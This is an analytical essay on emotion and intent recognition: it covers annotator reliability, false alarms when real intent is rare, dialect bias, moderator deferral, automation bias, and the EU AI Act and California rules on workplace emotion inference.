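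These objections show that a person's report isn't always correct or available. They are still compatible with a more modest rule that treats observers' judgments as evidence, but as fallible evidence that doesn't settle the question. A high score for distress could be a reason to ask someone how they are. Their answer would normally replace the score, and anyone who wanted to override it would need independent evidence, not more votes on the same message. For people who can't answer, a carer's long experience of them would usually deserve more weight than strangers' labels.

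Inoshita's practical proposals fit this rule. A deployed system should disclose which emotion it attributed to someone and with what confidence, and let that person correct or reject the label. Inoshita argues that this procedure is needed even where the law permits emotion recognition, because legal limits on its use don't determine who decides what a permitted label means.

The best source on a person's emotions is that person, but she isn't necessarily the best source on everything about her conduct. The waiter knows best whether she felt angry, while her colleagues are better placed to say how her message came across. Her manager should listen to her account of what she meant to do, but can also check it against what she did next, such as asking a colleague to swap shifts.

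## Acting on predicted emotion or intent

The waiter's manager can ask her what she meant before deciding anything. Organisations that run software on thousands of messages, voices or faces may not ask. An employer may use a score to reject an applicant, or a school may use one to discipline a pupil. These are consequential decisions, meaning they materially affect someone's work, education, liberty, health or access to services.

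### Five premises behind an automatic decision

Suppose a model gives a message a score of 0.8 for "intends harm", and an organisation acts on the score without further checks. The score can justify the action only if five premises hold:

1. The model's output matches the annotators' judgements.
2. The annotators' judgements track the writer's actual state.
3. Both of these hold for the writer's group and for the setting in which the organisation uses the model.
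4. The state, if real, justifies the action.
5. The cut-off reflects the cost of each kind of error.

Errors in the first two premises compound. Suppose a model matches the annotators' majority answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and the majority answer is right about the writer 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is right about the writer only 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7, plus 0.2 × 0.3 for cases where the errors cancel out). A developer who tests the model only against the annotators' labels will measure its accuracy as 80%.

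Even a match with the annotators can be hard to establish. The three people who labelled the Hemingway novel for Ohman and Koufakou were all women in their mid-20s and native English speakers, yet one marked emotions in only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. Her agreement with the other two is an F1 score of about 0.08 if her blanks count as "no emotion", and 0.38 to 0.39 if they count as missing answers. Ohman and Koufakou concluded that she had engaged little with the task, and treated the blanks as missing. A team that counted them as "no emotion" would have trained and tested its model on very different labels.

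### Hiring, classrooms, policing and self-harm

In hiring, the weakest step is the one from an applicant's predicted state to a decision about them. A nervous applicant may do the job well, so even software that detected nervousness perfectly would not justify a rejection. An employer would need evidence that the predicted state affects job performance, which annotators' votes can't provide. HireVue, a video interview company, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It said the visual analysis added little to what its software could predict from applicants' words.

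Classroom monitoring already fails at the labelling stage, because observers can't reliably see whether a pupil is paying attention. A pupil may stare out of the window while working through a problem, or look at the screen while daydreaming. Annotators' votes record only how attentive pupils look, which may be an especially poor guide for some autistic pupils. A teacher can check whether a pupil is following by asking a question.

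Anger is not an offence, so police could not justify a search or an arrest by detecting it, even correctly. Intent to commit violence might justify one, but people who don't know a dialect can mistake a joke in it for a threat, and real intent is so rare that most alarms will be false. A search or an arrest also harms an innocent person.

Self-harm detection is easier to justify than the other three, because offering help is right if someone intends suicide. The hard parts are inferring intent from text and choosing the cut-off. Sending police to someone's home requires a much higher cut-off than showing them a helpline number.

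### False alarms when real intent is rare

In a hypothetical example, a platform screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 (0.1%) express a real intent to harm. Its model flags 90 of them, along with 5% of the other 99,900 messages, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

The 90% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a flag is correct. For at least half the flags to be correct, the model could raise no more than 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.09% instead of 5%.

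Now suppose that writers of one dialect send 20,000 of the messages, and that the model wrongly flags 10% of their harmless messages because its annotators tended to read the dialect as threatening. Real intent is as common among these writers as among the others, and the model catches 90% of it in both groups.

| Writers | Messages | Real intent | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
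| Dialect group | 20,000 | 20 | 18 | 1,998 | 0.9% |
| Everyone else | 80,000 | 80 | 72 | 3,996 | 1.8% |

The dialect group sends 20% of the messages but receives a third of the false alarms. A flag on one of its members is half as likely to be correct as a flag on anyone else, so a police officer or moderator who treats all flags alike will be wrong about this group more often.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of messages a person sends. If each harmless message has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, someone who sends 50 has a 92% chance of at least one flag. At 10% per message, the chance is 99.5%. Real errors are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar phrases, so some writers would rarely be flagged and others would be flagged repeatedly.

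### An emotion system and an intent system in use

Amazon sells emotion analysis as part of Rekognition, a service that other companies build into their own software. For each face in an image, Rekognition returns emotions such as "happy", "sad" or "angry", each with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Amazon's developer guide warns that these results are based only on the appearance of the face and that customers should not use them to determine someone's internal emotional state. For example, the guide says, a person may make a sad face without being sad.

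The warning relies on each customer to respect the limit, although a label reading "sad, 92" suggests the opposite interpretation. Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it announced that it would retire emotion inference from its own face-analysis service. It cited the lack of an agreed definition of emotion and the difficulty of generalising from faces to feelings across uses, regions and demographic groups.

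OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detects ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. In September 2025 it announced that trained staff would review signs of acute distress in teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and could alert the parents. It acknowledged that some alerts would be false.

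In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate in the hypothetical example. With the same error rates as in that example, only 0.9% of flags would be right.

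OpenAI did not publish its detector's real error rates. It did say that, in general, detecting rare events means tolerating false positives, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. The estimates count messages with signs of intent rather than confirmed cases, so they are subject to the same uncertainty.

In the same report, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses to serious mental health situations and agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If each clinician approved half the responses, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and these figures would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

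The clinicians judged whether ChatGPT had responded well, so their agreement does not measure how accurately anyone can tell from a message that its writer is suicidal. But it shows that experts disagree substantially even about what a good reply looks like, which is a better-defined question.

### The case for early help

The best argument for using such predictions is that someone at risk may get help they would otherwise not get. Nobody can read every message on a large platform. In the hypothetical example, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each message would need more than 3,300 hours to read all 100,000. Reading only the 5,085 flagged messages would take about 170 hours and reach 90 of the 100 people at risk, assuming each sent one message. Most of the flags are wrong, but a flagged message is about 18 times as likely as an average message to come from someone at risk.

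Whether a flag that is usually wrong justifies an action depends on the action. Let p be the probability that a flagged person really is at risk, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the cost of acting if they are not. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

The next table applies this rule to three actions. The ratios of benefit to cost are also hypothetical.

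| Action | Benefit if right ÷ cost if wrong | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 200 | 0.5% |
| Have a trained person read the conversation | 100 | 1.0% |
| Send police to the person's home | 5 | 17% |

When 1.8% of flags are right, the first two actions are worthwhile and the third is not. For the dialect group, where 0.9% of flags are right, even having a stranger read the conversation is not quite worthwhile. So the same policy can be justified for one group but not for another. In this calculation, p must also be the probability that the person is at risk, which a vote share or a model's confidence score does not provide.

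A system can use the score to select conversations for human review rather than as a verdict. Suppose trained reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases among the flags and wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms. They would confirm 72 real cases and about 100 false ones, so p rises from 1.8% to about 42%. Stronger action may then be justified, because the reviewers have added information from the rest of the conversation. But review also raises the number of people missed from 10 to 28 of the original 100, because the reviewers dismiss 18 real cases that the model flagged.

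Early help can also do harm when the prediction behind it is wrong. A teenager whose parents receive an alert about a private conversation may stop confiding in anyone, including the software. OpenAI's published accounts do not establish how often that happens. A fair test would compare outcomes for people the system flagged with outcomes for similar people it did not flag.

### Deferring uncertain cases to a moderator

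Deferral divides the work differently. The software decides the cases in which it is confident and passes the rest to a person. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system of this kind using conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. For toxicity it works in four steps:

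1. The developer sets aside comments with known labels that the model has not trained on.
2. For each comment, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. The developer finds the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new comment, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

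If a comment has a probability of 0.85 for "toxic", the system keeps only that label and makes the decision automatically. If the probabilities are 0.62 for "toxic" and 0.38 for "not toxic", the system keeps both labels and sends the comment to a moderator.

If new comments resemble the ones set aside, the set of labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee is one reason to prefer conformal prediction to an arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't apply to each group separately. If 5% of comments are in a dialect, the system could include the correct label for only 60% of them and still average 90% by including it for 91.6% of the others. The "correct" label is also just the majority vote, so if that vote is prejudiced, the guarantee applies to the prejudiced label.

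The framework has a second reason to call a moderator. The model also predicts how much annotators would disagree, on a scale given by

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

where a is the share of annotators who voted "toxic". A unanimous vote scores 0, a 3–2 vote scores 0.8 and an even split scores 1. Conformal prediction puts an interval around the predicted score. Moderators choose a threshold, and a comment goes to review if the top of its interval exceeds it. This lets them decide how much controversy the software may handle alone.

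Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained the system on about 316,000 comments from news sites, each labeled by at least ten annotators, and tested it on about 39,000 more. The table compares one version of the system with an otherwise similar model that did not learn to predict disagreement.

| Measure | Without disagreement prediction | With disagreement prediction |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, all comments | 71.6 | 72.5 |
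| F1 score, comments with only one plausible label | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| Share of comments with two plausible labels that the model had got wrong | 40.8% | 41.1% |

Deferral clearly helped. The model did much better on the comments it kept than on all comments, and its predictions were wrong for about four in ten of the comments it deferred because of uncertainty. Learning to predict disagreement added little to either result.

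Finding the comments that annotators disagreed about was harder, as in the earlier experiments on Arabic comments and emotion. To catch 85% of them, this version also had to send moderators about 56% of the comments below the disagreement threshold. If annotators disagreed about 300 of 1,000 comments, moderators would receive 255 of these and 392 others, or nearly two-thirds of the total. This happened because the intervals were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so a predicted disagreement of 0.5 could mean anything from 0.18 to 0.82.

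Another version did better, catching 95% of contested comments while sending on 40–43% of the rest. But its intervals contained the true disagreement score only 79% of the time, instead of the 90% they were supposed to guarantee.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested their system entirely on stored comments, without moderators. Because they kept only comments with many annotators, 38.5% of their data was toxic, compared with 7.9% of the original collection. They acknowledge that they have not tested the system on a more realistic mix. The share of deferred comments that are real errors could be quite different in such a mix.

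Deferral also can't help when the model is confidently wrong. If most annotators misread a dialect joke as a threat, a well-trained model may confidently label similar jokes as threats, and no moderator will see them. A platform can find such errors only by having people check a random sample of the cases that the model labeled without review.

### Do reviewers correct the score or follow it?

Human review raised p from 1.8% to 42% in the example because the reviewers formed their own judgement. If they had approved every flag, p would have stayed at 1.8%. Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that people often defer to software, a tendency called automation bias.

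Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
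| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The radiologists had the same evidence in front of them that the software had supposedly analysed, as does a moderator who sees one flagged message and its score. A moderator may be in a weaker position, because a radiologist can learn from later tests whether a suspicious mammogram showed cancer, while few moderators find out what a writer intended.

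Evidence from a system in real use is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the system display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

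The difference may arise because the hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could consult records, which gave them grounds for doubting a score. This suggests that reviewers of predicted emotion or intent should see the surrounding conversation and record their own view before they see the score. They also need enough time and the authority to disagree. An organisation can check whether review is working by including some cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the reviewers correct.

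### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the ban took effect in February 2025. The Act exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret this exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. The guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, but not to a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions.

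The ban largely excludes text-only systems. The amended Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The article containing the ban refers only to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban using the definition above. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotion from a person's face or typing rhythm, but not from the words of a message. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

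Systems that are not banned may still count as high-risk, which brings extensive duties. The high-risk category includes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, and many systems used in hiring, managing workers and education, whatever data they analyse. A program that scores applicants' written answers for enthusiasm is therefore likely to be high-risk, though it is not banned.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The article on oversight requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. Separately, since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition where it is legal must inform the people exposed to it, with exceptions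 for some police work.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, says the burden on companies is heavier than expected partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared.

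Providers must also monitor their systems after release. Under the published version of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, so providers may have only three months to use them before the first high-risk duties apply.

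### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state (full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). It also bans collecting data from employees' nervous systems. The law sets no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws.

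California's ban covers text because the law defines a surveillance tool as anything that collects employees' data, communications or behaviour by means other than a person's direct observation. If a manager in California ran the waiter's message through an emotion classifier, the ban would probably apply. In the EU, the same use would probably not be banned, but the high-risk duties might apply to it from December 2027.

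| Use | EU AI Act | California AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer infers staff emotions from webcams | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Banned, with some exceptions |
| Employer infers staff emotions from written messages | Probably not banned; likely to be high-risk | Banned, with some exceptions |
| Video interview infers an applicant's emotions | Banned, according to the guidelines | Probably not covered, because an applicant is not yet an employee |
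| School infers pupils' emotions from their faces | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Not covered |
| Chat service infers suicidal intent from users' text | Outside the emotion recognition rules | Not covered |

The law may have a gap for safety tools. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that allowed these tools only if they did not use AI to infer workers' emotional states, among other things. The analysis called the practices that version targeted "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". The final law says that the ban does not prevent employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", but it does not clearly repeat the earlier condition. An employer might argue that this allows software meant to detect anger in drivers. A separate exemption covers some aircraft, defence and space work where federal law or a federal contract makes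 the surveillance reasonably necessary.

A larger gap is that the ban does not cover inferences about intent. A program that predicts from employees' messages who plans to resign or join a union is outside the ban unless it also infers their emotions. Earlier versions of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have prohibited inferences about workers engaging in legally protected activity, but legislators removed that provision.

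They also removed an explicit right for employees to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The final text still says an employee may recover a penalty, so employees' role in enforcement is unclear.

A second law addresses the use of scores in decisions. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that the bill SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision and must give notice. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that the governor signed a law requiring human oversight of these decisions. Wiley says SB 947 would take effect on 1 July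 2027. Corroboration will protect workers only if the reviewer needs evidence other than the score and can't simply agree with the software.

### What the rules leave open about labels

California's two laws regulate what employers do with predictions, but do not address how developers make the training labels. AB 1883 prohibits emotion inference altogether, so the ban applies regardless of how many annotators labeled a tool's training data.

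The EU's duties for high-risk systems extend to labels. Providers must use appropriate practices for annotation and labelling, state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation. Under these duties, a regulator could reasonably ask whether the label "anger" represents what someone felt or what observers saw.

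But the Act does not set a minimum number of annotators, require providers to keep individual votes, or require an annotator pool to include the people the system will judge. It also does not specify whether to train on majority labels or vote shares, or how to treat a vote that reflects prejudice. The missing technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Until then, a provider could describe its labelling procedure accurately and still use labels that encode one group's view of another.

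The 2026 amendment makes testing for bias easier. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. A platform that screens messages for self-harm could therefore have a legal basis for comparing its errors across ethnic groups, although the permission does not require it to do so.

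### Documentation, appeal and testing by group

Anyone deciding whether to act on a prediction needs to know which of the five premises have evidence behind them. Useful documentation would cover at least:

- the exact question that the annotators answered, and whether the label refers to perceived emotion, expressed emotion, felt emotion or intent
- who the annotators were, how many judged each item, and how the developer combined or excluded their votes
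- what evidence other than votes the developer has checked the output against, and for which groups and settings
- which action each cut-off triggers, and what the organisation assumed about the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

The organisation that uses the system has to supply the last item, because the developer may not know whether a score of 0.8 will lead to a helpline number or a police visit. The organisation should also record changes in how it uses the system. If it buys a model to rank messages and later uses it to suspend accounts, the original reasoning about consequences no longer applies.

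People need to know about a label before they can appeal it. Beyond the disclosure and correction that Inoshita proposes, they should be able to see which message the label came from and add context. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and have the power to reverse that decision. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but the explanation doesn't by itself reverse the decision.

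An appeal can restore a suspended account, but it can't undo a police visit or an alert to a teenager's parents. Independent review has to come before actions like these. When there is no time for a full review, as with an apparent suicide attempt, a trained person should at least read the conversation first and, if possible, contact the user.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. If writers appeal 5% of the 4,995 false alarms, the platform will learn of only about 250, and writers who distrust the platform or don't speak its main language may appeal least. To compare error rates across groups, the platform therefore needs a random sample of messages, including ones the system did not flag, and the best available evidence of what each writer meant.

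Measuring false alarms this way is feasible. With 400 harmless messages from each group, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 3 points for a rate of 10%, which is enough to reveal a difference like the one in the dialect example. Missed cases are much harder to measure because, if 0.1% of messages express real intent, a random sample needs about 100,000 messages from each group to include 100 such cases. A platform may never collect that many from a small group, and it would then have no direct evidence that the system protects that group's members as well as everyone else.
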